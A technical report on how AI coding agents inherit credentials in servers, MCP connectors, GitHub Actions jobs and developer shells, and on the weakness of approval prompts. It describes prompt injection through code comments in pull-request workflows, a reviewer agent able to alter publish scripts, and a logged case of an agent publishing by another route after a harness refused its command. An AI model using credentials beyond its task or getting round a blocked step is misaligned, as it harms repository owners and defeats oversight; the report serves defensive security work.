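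Suppose an online shop runs on a server whose role may read every entry under "shop" in the secrets manager. The entries include a database password and the key for a payment company. The shop's software fetches both when it starts. The team then adds an agent to the server to summarise error messages. Nobody gives the agent either secret, but it can run a command that requests the payment key from the manager. The manager's command-line tool finds the credentials for the server's role by the usual search. The manager checks that the credentials are valid and that the role may read the entry, then returns the key.

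These checks, too, identify the role but not the program using it. The agent can therefore fetch every entry that the shop's software can, although it needs none of them to summarise error messages. If the policy also allows the role to list entries, the agent does not have to know their names beforehand. The manager's log may record each request, but under the server's role, so the agent's requests look much like the shop's.

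Some teams use a startup script to fetch secrets from a secrets manager and put them in the application's environment variables. An agent that the application starts may then inherit the secrets without contacting the manager.

A program also needs a credential to open the secrets manager, which engineers sometimes call the "secret zero" problem. The simplest solution is to store a long-lived token in a file or variable, but anybody who copies that token may be able to read every secret in the manager.

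The platform can instead supply the first credential. The Kubernetes guide includes a pod with a two-hour token whose audience is "vault", which is also the name of a popular secrets manager. Kubernetes replaces the token before it expires. The application presents the token to the secrets manager, which can check with the cluster that it is still valid. Other services should reject a token for this audience, and a copy stops working within two hours.

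Short-lived tokens that are replaced automatically are safer than a permanent token, mainly against thieves who copy a token and use it elsewhere. They do little against an unintended user in the same container, because a current token is always available at a known path. Kubernetes lets the team choose which containers receive the token file, so running the agent in a separate container without the file would help. Short lifetimes and automatic replacement solve the problem of distributing the first credential, but they do not determine which programs on the host should have it.

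### Local MCP servers

The connectors that agents use under MCP are called MCP servers, even when they run on the user's laptop. A local server that connects to an online project tracker usually needs a key for the tracker. Under the MCP specification, the server should take this key from its environment.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the standard's July revision, sets out a procedure for remote servers, which communicate over the web. The procedure is based on OAuth, a standard that lets a user approve limited access without sharing a password. The server first lists the permissions it requires. The harness opens a browser page where the user can approve them, then receives a token that only that server should accept. If a later operation needs wider permissions, the server rejects the request and the harness can request a new token.

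The July revision of Model Context Protocol tightened this procedure. The harness must now check that the reply came from the login service it contacted, if that service identifies itself, and it cannot reuse one login service's client credentials at another. These changes apply only to remote servers.

There is a reasonable case for treating local servers differently. A local server normally runs under the user's account and can already read the user's files, so a login between it and the harness would protect very little. The permissions that the server's key carries at the project tracker matter more. The specification leaves these to the person who creates the key, who may be able to restrict it to reading a single project.

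The user often creates a key on the tracker's website and pastes it into the harness's configuration file, beside the command that starts the server. The harness then passes the key to the server as an environment variable. This is closer to a deliberate grant than most of the searches described above, because a person has chosen one service and one key for the agent to use.

An agent may gain more access than its user intended. Suppose an issue tracker's server offers the agent one tool, for reading issues, but the server's key, stored in a configuration file, can also delete projects. Unless a sandbox or file rule prevents it, the agent can run shell commands that read the key and use it without going through the server, so it could delete projects even though the server offers no tool for that.

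Other local servers have no key in their configuration because they find one themselves. A cloud storage server built on Boto3 would run the AWS credential search and could use the developer's saved login. Someone checking the configuration file for secrets would find none, although the agent could reach everything the server's tools allowed under that login.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries recently passed 400 million, four times as many as earlier in the year. This figure counts how often programmers and automated systems fetch the libraries, so it does not show what share of MCP servers use long-lived keys.

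Remote servers can also rely on such keys, because the OAuth procedure covers only the connection between the harness and the server. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that the specification does not govern how a server logs in to the services behind it, which may involve an API key. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the user's token to those services. If the server uses one key for all its users, their requests appear to come from a single customer, even though each user approved the agent's access separately in a browser.

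## Agents added to build and deployment jobs

In continuous integration, a build system automatically builds and tests each code change. The build machine often starts with no credentials and receives them from the build system as each job begins, whereas a developer's laptop collects them over months. One widely used build system is GitHub Actions, from Microsoft's code-hosting service GitHub.

A run starts with an event, such as somebody uploading a change or commenting on an issue. GitHub looks in the repository for workflow files that respond to that event. A workflow file divides the work into jobs and each job into steps. Each job runs on a machine that GitHub calls a runner. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines that it discards after one job, but an organisation can supply its own runners and reuse them. The steps of a job run in order on the same runner and normally share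 its files.

A workflow step either runs commands written in the workflow file or uses an action, which is a packaged program, often from someone else. In *A trust checklist for GitHub Actions*, Houwing (2026) describes the line that names an action as an instruction to execute someone else's code, and thinks it gets much less scrutiny than it deserves. A team can add an agent as an action or as a command that starts the agent's ordinary program.

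### What GitHub supplies to a job

GitHub creates a job token, GITHUB_TOKEN, before each job begins. According to GitHub's *automatic token authentication*, the token works only for the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes or after 24 hours at most. A "permissions" section in the workflow file sets what the token can do, such as whether it can change code or only read it. The section can cover the whole workflow or a single job, but not a single step.

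GitHub warns that an action can get the token from the job's context, a set of values that GitHub provides to the job, "even if the workflow does not explicitly pass" the token to the action. The only reliable way to limit what an action can do with the token is therefore to restrict the token's permissions.

An agent started by a plain command does not automatically get the token in its environment, but it may find a copy on disk. Most jobs begin with checkout, GitHub's action for downloading the repository. According to *Checkout v7*, GitHub's guide to the current version, checkout still saves the token by default so that later git commands work. Since version 6 it has stored the token in a separate file in the runner's temporary directory instead of the repository's git settings. This makes it harder to publish the token by accident with the project's files, but an agent in a later step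 can still run "git push". The copy remains until the job ends unless the workflow sets the persist-credentials option to false.

GitLab also creates a token for each job, but it puts the token in the environment of every command the job runs, under the name CI_JOB_TOKEN. This is one of the three variables that GitLab's editor and command-line agents withhold on a developer's machine. The token gets its rights from the person who started the job, but it works with fewer services than that person's own login. The same agent may therefore have more access when a senior maintainer starts the job than when a new contributor does. On GitHub, the workflow file and the repository's settings determine the token's permissions.

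### Secrets and cloud logins

Other credentials come from secrets stored in a repository's or organisation's settings. A workflow refers to a secret by name and can supply its value to one step or a whole job. Anyone who can change the workflow can add such a reference. PyPI (2025), the main public store for Python packages, reported in September that attackers had modified workflows in many repositories to send publishing tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but apparently did not use them on PyPI.

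One workflow can also call another, so an organisation can maintain a shared build procedure in one place. The caller can list the secrets to pass, or write "secrets: inherit" to pass them all. Whoever maintains the shared workflow can then give any of those secrets to a new agent without changing the caller's file. In a security roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that this kind of inheritance can expose credentials to "execution paths that were never explicitly approved". It announced scoped secrets, which a team could tie to a particular workflow or branch.

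A team can attach secrets to an environment, a named deployment target such as "production", and require a person to approve each job that uses that environment. This is close to an explicit authorisation decision, but the approval covers the whole job, including any agent in it, rather than a single step.

Many teams now use signed identity tokens instead of storing cloud keys as secrets. A job with the "id-token: write" permission can request a token from GitHub that identifies its repository, branch and workflow. The cloud provider checks the signature and these details, then returns temporary credentials for a role. PyPI also accepts these tokens, through Trusted Publishing. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but the token does not identify the step that requested it, so an agent in another step of the job can request one too. The usual login actions also put the temporary credentials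 into the environment of every later step.

### A reviewer in a release job

Suppose a team publishes a software package whenever somebody merges a change into its main branch. One job tests the package, marks the release in the repository, publishes the package and uploads its documentation to cloud storage. The team then adds an AI reviewer to check the change before publication.

```yaml
on:
  push:
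    branches: [main]
jobs:
  release:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: write
      id-token: write
    env:
      TEST_DB_PASSWORD: ${{ secrets.TEST_DB_PASSWORD }}
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      - run: make test
      - uses: example/ai-reviewer@v1
        with:
          model_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
      - run: make publish
        env:
          PUBLISH_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.PUBLISH_TOKEN }}
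```

The reviewer adds three lines to the file. The only credential listed in them is the key for reaching the model, but the reviewer can use considerably more credentials.

| Credential | Supplied to | Can the reviewer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Job token, able to change code | Whole job | Yes |
| Checkout's saved copy of the token | Whole job, as a file | Yes |
| Test database password | Whole job | Yes |
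| Cloud storage login | Whole job, on request | Yes |
| Model key | Reviewer's step | Yes, as intended |
| Publishing token | Publishing step | Not directly |

The reviewer could still exploit the publishing token in the last row. GitHub does not put the token in the reviewer's environment, but the reviewer runs earlier on the same machine as the publishing step. If it changed the script behind "make publish", the next step would run the changed script with the token in its environment. The reviewer could also alter the package, which the publishing step would then upload.

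A step can also get secrets more directly, by reading them from the runner program's memory, because any step on GitHub's Linux runners can become the machine's administrator without a password. In March 2025, attackers altered a popular action called tj-actions/changed-files to search this memory and print the secrets it found. Supplying a secret to a single step is still worthwhile because it prevents accidental exposure and shows reviewers what each step is supposed to use, but it does not isolate that step from a misbehaving program in the same job.

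### Giving the reviewer its own job

The team can avoid most of this by moving the reviewer to a separate job.

```yaml
jobs:
  review:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: example/ai-reviewer@v1
        with:
          model_key: ${{ secrets.MODEL_KEY }}
  release:
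    needs: review
    # the original job, without the reviewer
```

When a permissions section lists any permission, GitHub sets almost all the others to none. The review job's token can therefore read the code but not change it, and the job cannot request an identity token. The review job also has neither the database password nor the publishing token. It runs on a different machine from the release job, so it cannot edit the files that the release job will publish. The "needs" line makes the release job wait until the review job succeeds.

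The reviewer can write its findings to the job's log without further permission. Posting them as a comment requires write access, but the team could keep that access out of the agent's job by having another job post the text.

The reviewer still has access it could use outside its task. It has the model key and can read the source code, which may be private. GitHub also wrote in its March roadmap that its runners allowed unrestricted outbound network access, and it planned to add a firewall. If the team uses its own runner on a cloud machine, the agent may also be able to get the credentials for that machine's role from the metadata service.

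The remaining connection is the cache, where jobs save downloaded components to speed up later runs. A job that can write to the cache can plant a file that a more privileged job later restores and runs. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) made the main branch's cache read-only for runs triggered by events that people without write access to the repository can cause. This protection does not apply to the example, which runs after a merge, because only people with write access can merge. GitHub now has a cache-mode setting for individual jobs, which the team could use to make the reviewer's access read-only.

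Moving the reviewer out of the release job still leaves the tests there, running code from every component the package depends on. *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* relays advice from the Python project's security developer to build and publish in separate workflows. The reasoning predates agents, and a team that had already followed the advice would have had a less dangerous place to add an agent.

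Some agents can use the job token to reach their model. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent gained this option in 2026, so teams no longer need to store a personal access token for it. This removes a long-lived secret, but the harness must then hold the job token, and the permissions section becomes the main control on what else the agent can do with it.

### When strangers can start a job

On GitHub, a contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request. An outsider usually makes the change in a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account. For a pull request from a fork, the event that starts the workflow determines whether the job runs with the project's secrets.

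| Event | Who can cause it | Credentials when an outsider causes it |
|---|---|---|
| push | People with write access | Not applicable |
| pull_request | Anyone, from a fork | Read-only job token, no other secrets |
| pull_request_target | Anyone, from a fork | Project's job token and secrets |
| issue_comment | Anyone who can comment | Project's job token and secrets |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how the two pull request events differ. Under pull_request, GitHub runs the workflow file as the pull request would change it. An outsider may have written that file, so GitHub withholds the secrets. Under pull_request_target, GitHub takes the workflow file and, by default, the code from the project's main branch. GitHub considers this safe because nothing from the fork runs unless the workflow's author arranges it.

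Workflow authors often run an outsider's change with credentials because the tests require them. This mistake is called a "pwn request" and has caused several attacks on software projects. Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026) reports a warning from two security developers at the Python Software Foundation that a few events let complete outsiders trigger workflows, possibly with the project's secrets available.

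Developers who add an AI reviewer to a workflow have another reason to choose the riskier event, `pull_request_target`. The model key is usually stored as a secret, and GitHub withholds it when an outsider's change triggers `pull_request`, so the reviewer cannot run. Under `pull_request_target`, the reviewer can use the key and run on that change.

GitHub's argument for that event is also weaker when the job contains an agent. GitHub advises workflow authors to make sure that outsiders' code is "only ever inspected as data and never executed". An agent reviewing the code does inspect it as data, but a comment in the code can contain a prompt injection that leads the agent to run commands. Researchers have tested such attacks on live workflows.

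GitHub's recent protections mostly address the older problem. Version 7 of checkout does not download a fork's code under pull_request_target unless the workflow's author sets an option whose name begins with "allow-unsafe" (GitHub, 2026). GitHub calls using this option "a deliberate security decision". The protection does not cover workflows triggered by issue_comment or those that fetch the change with another tool. An agent that reads the proposed change through GitHub's interface doesn't need checkout to download it.

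A broader measure blocks pull_request_target in public, but not private, repositories unless their owners explicitly allow it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) postponed enforcement from 2 November to 2 December. Owners can allow the event for particular workflow files, which makes somebody consider each case. But a policy that names a file would seem to keep allowing the event after somebody adds an agent to that file.

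GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) states that when an environment limits which branches may use it, GitHub checks pull_request_target jobs against the project's default branch. A team that allows only that branch to use its production secrets would therefore also allow a job started by a stranger's pull request, unless the environment also requires a person's approval.

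### What current workflows declare

In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) measured how often projects use controls of this kind. In October 2026 they selected 196,938 non-fork GitHub repositories with at least 300 commits (saved changes) and activity within the past year. They searched the repositories' workflow file histories for four signs of a coding agent: a known action, a command that starts an agent, a setup file for GitHub's Copilot, and the header of a GitHub Agentic Workflow. GitHub Agentic Workflows is a tool that turns a written description of an agent's task into a workflow file.

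They found 6,345 repositories that had used agentic workflows at some point, and 9,265 such workflows in the latest versions. About 38% of these were mainly for reviewing changes, 34% for sorting issues, and only 6% for writing code.

Two authors checked a sample of the matches by hand. They confirmed 96% of those based on known actions but only 82% of those based on commands. Some of the commands installed an agent without running it. The researchers also checked 200 unflagged workflows, chosen because they contained words such as "agent", and found that 11 ran one.

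Among workflows that an issue or comment can start, 85% restrict who may start them, but only 19% declare the job token's permissions. Workflows that run on a schedule or that somebody starts by hand declare permissions more often and restrict who may start them less often. They have less need for that restriction, because a schedule has no outsider to exclude and GitHub already requires write access to start a workflow by hand. Of the 327 workflows that use pull_request_target, only 55% restrict who may start them.

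An agent can still read text from strangers even when the workflow restricts who can start it. If a maintainer asks an agent to summarise a stranger's bug report, the maintainer passes the check and the agent reads the report with the job's credentials available. The permissions section limits the damage in that case, but most of these workflows leave it out.

The other 81% of workflows don't necessarily give their agents too much power. When a workflow declares no permissions, GitHub uses the repository's default, which often comes from the organisation. That default may be read-only, as it has been for new organisations and personal repositories since 2023, or it may allow writing almost everywhere. The 19% that declare permissions don't necessarily restrict them, because a declaration can grant every permission available.

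*github actions security in python packages (2026)* has the same limitation. It flags 102,235 repositories of Python packages for excessive permissions, but reports its counts as upper bounds because scanning workflow files does not reveal a repository's settings.

There is some reason to doubt that most of the undeclared cases are read-only, because an agent that labels issues or posts reviews has to write to GitHub. If its workflow declares no permissions and still works, either the default allows writing or the agent uses another credential, such as a personal access token stored as a secret, which may give access to more than one repository. GHAgentCI does not distinguish between these possibilities. Even if the default is safe, somebody chose it for all of a repository's jobs, perhaps years before any of them contained an agent.

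Agents are also becoming harder to find in workflow files. In the second quarter of 2025, 74% of newly detected agentic workflows used a dedicated action, which a security team can search for by name. By the third quarter of 2026, that share had fallen to 42%, and the share that started an agent with a command had risen from 7% to 28%.

Ogenrwot and colleagues estimate that 20% of repositories remove all their detected agentic workflows within three months, and 44% within a year. Deleting a workflow file does not delete the secrets it used, so a model key or access token stored for an abandoned agent stays in the repository's settings, available to other workflows, until somebody removes or revokes it.

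### What the logs record

GHAgentCI covers what workflow files declare, not what happened when the workflows ran. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides run logs for GitHub Agentic Workflows. It identified 25,014 such workflows in 5,051 repositories and saved 562,877 non-empty sets of logs from a 90-day period ending in September 2026. Only 6,040 of the workflows had any logs in that period.

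Counting workflows can understate how often a risky event starts one. Of the workflows with logs, 59 (about 1%) ran under pull_request_target, but they produced 13% of the logs. That is roughly 1,250 logs each, compared with about 53 for each scheduled workflow. In a busy project, a workflow that responds to pull requests runs whenever somebody contributes, so one poorly chosen permission can apply to many strangers' contributions. The logs do not show how many of these runs had powerful tokens.

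Logs show restrictions working at different points. In one run, a filter withheld an issue's contents from the agent, which reported that it could not finish sorting the issue. In another, the harness refused a shell command the agent had requested to publish a summary, and the agent published it another way. This did no harm because publishing was the agent's assigned task, but blocking one command had not removed its ability to publish.

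In August 2026, an agent in a repository for Microsoft's Azure developer tools read 49 pull requests and drafted new instructions for the project's coding assistant. The repository's settings, a limit outside the harness, did not allow the workflow to open a pull request, so it saved its changes on a separate branch and described them in an issue. A maintainer then revised and merged the changes.

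## Why adding an agent seldom triggers a decision

In the earlier examples, an agent got its access after a developer typed a command, a team merged a workflow file, or an administrator gave a server a role. These actions were deliberate, but that doesn't mean any of these people decided to let the agent use the credentials.

### Five tests

An explicit authorisation decision is a recorded choice, by someone able to refuse, that this agent may use these resources for this purpose. That definition gives five tests:

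1. The decision names the agent, the resources and the purpose.
2. It precedes the access.
3. Someone could have refused.
4. There is a record of it.
5. Someone can withdraw it.

People often give an agent a purpose without naming any resources. A developer who writes "triage these tickets", for example, leaves the model to work out which operations it needs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) call this implicit delegation in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Explicit delegation produces something that a program can check, such as a token that works only for certain operations on certain files until a certain time. They add that a model's choice to call a tool is not an authorisation decision, because the model only proposes an action and the system around it must decide whether to allow it. If a service accepts the request, that shows only that the credential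 worked, not that anyone authorised the action.

The table applies the tests to five common events.

| Event | Names agent, resources and purpose | Precedes access | Someone could refuse | On record | Someone can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer starts an agent in a logged-in shell | No | No | Only by not starting it | Shell history at most | Only by stopping the agent or revoking the developer's logins |
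| Team merges a workflow file | Agent, and sometimes permissions | Yes | Yes, if changes need review | Yes | Yes, by reverting the change |
| User accepts an OAuth consent screen | Application and permissions, seldom purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the service | Usually |
| User clicks to approve one command | Command only | Precedes the command, not the access | Yes | Session transcript at most | Not once the command has run |
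| Administrator creates a service account for the agent | Agent and resources, and purpose if the request states it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Running an agent from a logged-in shell leaves the weakest evidence that anyone decided what it could access. The developer chose to run a program, and could have withheld a particular credential only by remembering it and removing it first. Adding the agent through a workflow file leaves better evidence because there is a dated record of who approved the change, although that record may contain little about access.

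Before an application receives the permissions it requests, a consent screen shows the user those permissions and the application's name, but seldom the task they are for. Surapani and colleagues point out that a permission such as "files.read" does not specify which documents the agent needs or when it will have finished with them.

The product can also weaken users' control after they consent. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot let users mark each connected tool "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes acted without asking, for instance when it created an email draft, and users could not prevent this without cutting off the tool. In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, the researchers found no way within the application to withdraw access to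 a folder permanently, because an old session kept its access when reopened. These products change often, so either finding may be out of date. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems, mostly from academic papers, and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

The five tests establish that somebody made a decision, but not that it was a good one. A service account can pass all of them and still be a mistake, for example if the administrator gives it every right in the company's cloud.

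### An argument from the triggers of access reviews

Most large organisations have procedures for deciding who gets access to what. An access review checks whether a principal should have its rights, and typically takes place when a person joins or changes jobs, when somebody requests a new permission, or when a team needs a new key. Many also periodically review existing accounts and have managers confirm that each still needs its rights.

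An agent can pass through all of this unnoticed, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. Services check the principal, not the program acting for it.
2. The agent runs as an existing principal.
3. New principals, new grants and new secrets are what trigger access reviews.
4. Adding an agent creates none of these.

Adding an agent triggers no access review. The periodic check does little to help, because it lists the developer but not the agent. A manager sees the developer's name beside the repository and the database, and confirms that the developer still works on both.

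Each premise has exceptions, and some are large enough to change the conclusion.

**Services check the principal.** This is mostly true of remote services, as the earlier examples of API keys and cloud roles showed. The exceptions are mostly on the local machine, where some operating systems control access by application. On a phone, for example, an app needs the owner's permission to use the camera. macOS requires similar permission for certain folders, but it generally treats a command-line program as part of the terminal application that started it, so a permission the developer once gave the terminal also covers the agent. Codex's sandbox is a better counterexample, because the operating system restricts the agent's commands without restricting the developer's other programs. A sandbox may keep an agent away from a key, but the remote service checks only the credential, so it will accept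 the key if the agent reaches it.

**The agent runs as an existing principal.** Access procedures cover the creation of accounts, so an agent that runs under an existing account seldom triggers a decision. If an organisation creates a separate account for each agent, the procedures cover what that account can reach, but not any other access the agent gets from its host. For example, an agent with its own repository account, started on a developer's laptop, may also find the developer's saved cloud login in the home directory.

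The other extreme is what Surapani and colleagues call shadow agents, which the organisation has not registered and does not govern. They run on a person's own permissions, on shared keys or on credentials in a local environment. Anyone trying to trace their actions later may find only a generic key.

**New principals, grants and secrets trigger access reviews.** When a team adds an agent to a workflow, somebody usually reviews the code change too, and can object to it. But code reviewers concentrate on the lines that changed. In the release job described earlier, the three lines added for the AI reviewer did not mention the job's token permissions or its database password. Often the workflow does not declare the token's permissions anywhere. *GHAgentCI* found that only 19% of the agentic workflows that an issue or comment can start declare them.

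Software procurement is a second kind of review, in which a company may examine an agent product's price, its contract and what happens to data sent to the model's provider. The company approves the product for many employees at once, before anyone knows which logins will be on each person's machine.

Some organisations go further, with explicit decisions about agents made by people who can refuse them. OpenAI's rules for its own use of Codex allow only two sandbox modes, one that permits reading and one that also permits writing in the workspace. Its network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes settings that let administrators fix how Claude Code sessions start or disable automatic approval altogether. Such decisions determine how far an agent can reach, but not necessarily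 which of a developer's credentials it may use within those limits.

The usual triggers can also miss later changes to an agent that somebody did review. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, observes that an agent's future behaviour can change while its identity and standing credentials stay the same. The cause might be a new model, a new tool, or instructions that the agent has rewritten for itself. A system that re-examines access only when somebody edits a policy or a permission would not respond to any of these. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains a tool for email or payments. They recommend a new approval whenever the set of tools changes.

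Adding an agent often requires someone to take out a subscription or create a key so that the harness can reach its model. A connector may also need a token, which a person creates on purpose. A careful company may review each of these. But the person approving a model key has to consider cost and which data may leave the company, and has no particular reason to ask about the database password that the agent will also be able to use.

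Installing an agent also involves a kind of consent. GitHub says that when a session of its Copilot command-line agent starts, the agent asks the user to confirm that they trust the files in the current directory, either for that session or for future ones too. The question is sensible because a repository can contain hostile text, but it covers only whether the files are safe for the agent to work with, not whether the agent should have the user's logins.

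The conclusion that adding an agent seldom triggers a decision therefore does not apply to agents with their own accounts or to connectors that use a consent screen, and it applies only partly where an organisation controls agents centrally. It applies best to an agent that a developer starts in a terminal or that a team adds to a server with an existing role.

### The case for inheritance

Someone could accept all of this and still see nothing wrong with inheritance. On this view, the company made its decision when it gave the developer access, and starting an agent is one way to use that access, much like opening an editor.

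Developers' tools have long run with the developer's own access rights. An editor can open every file its user can open, a compiler may run build scripts with the same rights, and a shell runs whatever its user types. Companies don't hold an access review when a programmer switches editors, and they would gain little by doing so. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* warns that "a shell command can do anything your user account can do". Responsibility remains clear because the developer started the tool and answers for the result. An objection to agents on these grounds would apply equally to package managers, which run strangers' installation scripts under the developer's account every day.

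The user also controls the environment, so a developer who doesn't want an agent to use the production database can log out of it, start a clean shell or work in a container. Bolin gave a version of this reason for restoring full inheritance in Codex. Full inheritance leaves that choice to the person who knows most about the machine and the task.

Restrictions can also lead people to work around them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened at OpenAI when Codex had to stop for approval at the edge of its sandbox. Many of the blocked actions were mundane, such as simple scripts or network requests. Frustrated users switched to a mode with no sandbox, wrote exceptions that were far too broad, or approved commands they didn't fully understand. In that account, a default that looked safer left some people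 with fewer protections than they would otherwise have had. Formal procedures can have the same effect on an organisation. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavyweight governance drives agent creation underground.

This argument is strong, and for some users it is sufficient. A programmer working alone on a personal project owns the files and accounts and bears any losses. They are entitled to authorise the agent they start, and any record of that decision would be only for their own use.

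### Where the comparison with an editor fails

The case weakens when the credentials give access to other people's property. A company that lets a developer read customer records has made a judgement about that developer, but it has not necessarily agreed to let the developer pass the access on. If the developer asked a colleague for help, most companies would expect the colleague to log in under their own account, however much the developer trusted them.

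An agent chooses its own operations, as the colleague does, whereas an editor saves the file its user tells it to save. The developer accountable for an agent's work may not have known that the agent would use a particular login.

Shajari adds that organisations can tolerate broad access for employees partly because an employee who could delete a database is also subject to professional norms, supervision and the prospect of losing their job. These controls lie outside the access system and do not transfer directly to software. They still apply to a developer supervising an agent, but this helps only if the developer actually supervises it, and supervision becomes less close as agents work for longer without interruption.

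The comparison with package managers is fair, but developers probably run those with too much authority as well, and attackers have repeatedly exploited that practice. It is therefore a weak reason to give the same authority to a program whose actions aren't fixed in advance.

Developers can control the environment only if they know what is in it. The searches described earlier can find a login that a developer saved months ago and has forgotten, and the developer can't make a considered choice to share a login they don't remember having.

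The hardest of these points to answer is that restrictions break work, but the same OpenAI account suggests that a narrow boundary need not interrupt most of it. In its illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and would have needed no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a similar report from Anthropic, that running commands in a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The remaining actions are the difficult ones, because the task may depend on them. That is a reason to decide on access to a few resources before the work starts, so that the developer doesn't face dozens of small questions during it.

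### What a command prompt shows

Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 pause during a task so that the user can approve or reject an action. One could argue that each response is an authorisation decision.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code includes a picture of such a prompt, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself and a line saying that the command requires approval. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, switch to automatic review, or refuse.

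The prompt does not show which credentials the command will use, so the user has to remember them. If a project's tests connect to the database specified in DATABASE_URL, the prompt looks the same whether that variable contains the address of a test database or of the one that serves customers. A cloud command likewise looks the same under a developer's administrator login as under a read-only role.

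Claude Code's presentation is not unusually poor. Wang and colleagues found that most approval prompts in these products show the raw command on a single line, and that a few show even less. Prompts for file changes give more detail and let the user compare the old and new text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports, the approval prompt was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, gives the script's name, but accepting it authorises everything in the script.

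Harness developers could display the account that is currently active for common tools, so that the user could notice a production login before approving a command. They perhaps could not show every login a command will use, because a program may search ten places for a cloud login, as the AWS tool does, and the harness cannot always determine in advance which one the program will find.

Some uses of credentials produce no prompt, because prompts generally concern actions that change something, and reading a secret does not. Claude Code runs a fixed set of commands that it classes as read-only, including cat and grep, without asking. An agent could apparently use these to read a saved key, unless somebody had added a rule against it or switched on a setting that restricts reading outside the project. A few exceptions do concern credentials. For example, Claude Code asks before a command that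 lists running processes if the command might also print their environment variables.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Several interviewees specifically ruled out credentials, passwords and tokens. Both preferences are reasonable, but they conflict when the file to be read contains a key. A person who would refuse an agent their repository token may also approve "git push" without noticing that the command uses the token.

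PegasusAI Studio, a platform for running scientific computing jobs, ties its prompts more closely to the consequences of an agent's actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a default level at which an agent may edit files in the user's project without asking, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory, where it might change its own permission settings. The agent must also ask before submitting a job to the computing system, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. The user can still choose a level that requires no confirmation.

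### Approvals that last

A user who tires of a prompt can usually stop it from returning. In Claude Code, a user who chooses not to be asked again about a shell command saves a rule in the project's settings. Anthropic states that the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. GitHub's agent also saves approvals by repository, but if the user permanently approves a web address, that approval applies in every session.

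A standing approval is like an explicit decision in some ways. Somebody made it, the settings file records it, and both products have commands for removing it. Anthropic also offers standing approval only when the prompt can show everything the saved rule would allow.

However, the rule allows any command that matches its text. A rule for "npm test" permits whatever the project defines as its tests, and that definition can change the next day. The credentials can change as well. If a developer saves a rule while logged in to a test account and later logs in to the production account, the same command runs without a prompt under the production login, even though nobody has approved that combination.

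These rules also accumulate. Wang and colleagues observe that each click widens what the agent may do, and that the products have no principled way to narrow it again. A developer can review the list, but has to think to do so.

Many developers have approved much more than individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. The figure was 5% for rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% for rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One settings file always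 allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

### How often people approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and a perfectly attentive user would approve them too, so neither figure proves that people are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. This suggests that people engage more when asked about the task as a whole, although they may reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because the plans are dangerous.

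An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence about attention. 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an artificial environment, without being told which behaviour was being measured. During each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after more than 50 earlier prompts.

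The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people stop considering a request because they have accepted so many like it. The absolute numbers call for more caution, because the testers had no code of their own at risk and were presumably keen to finish. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automated reviewer. Even if developers at work caught three times as many such commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

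Practitioners describe their own habits more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". For that person, a prompt is mainly a delay, and it is hard to treat the click as a considered grant of access.

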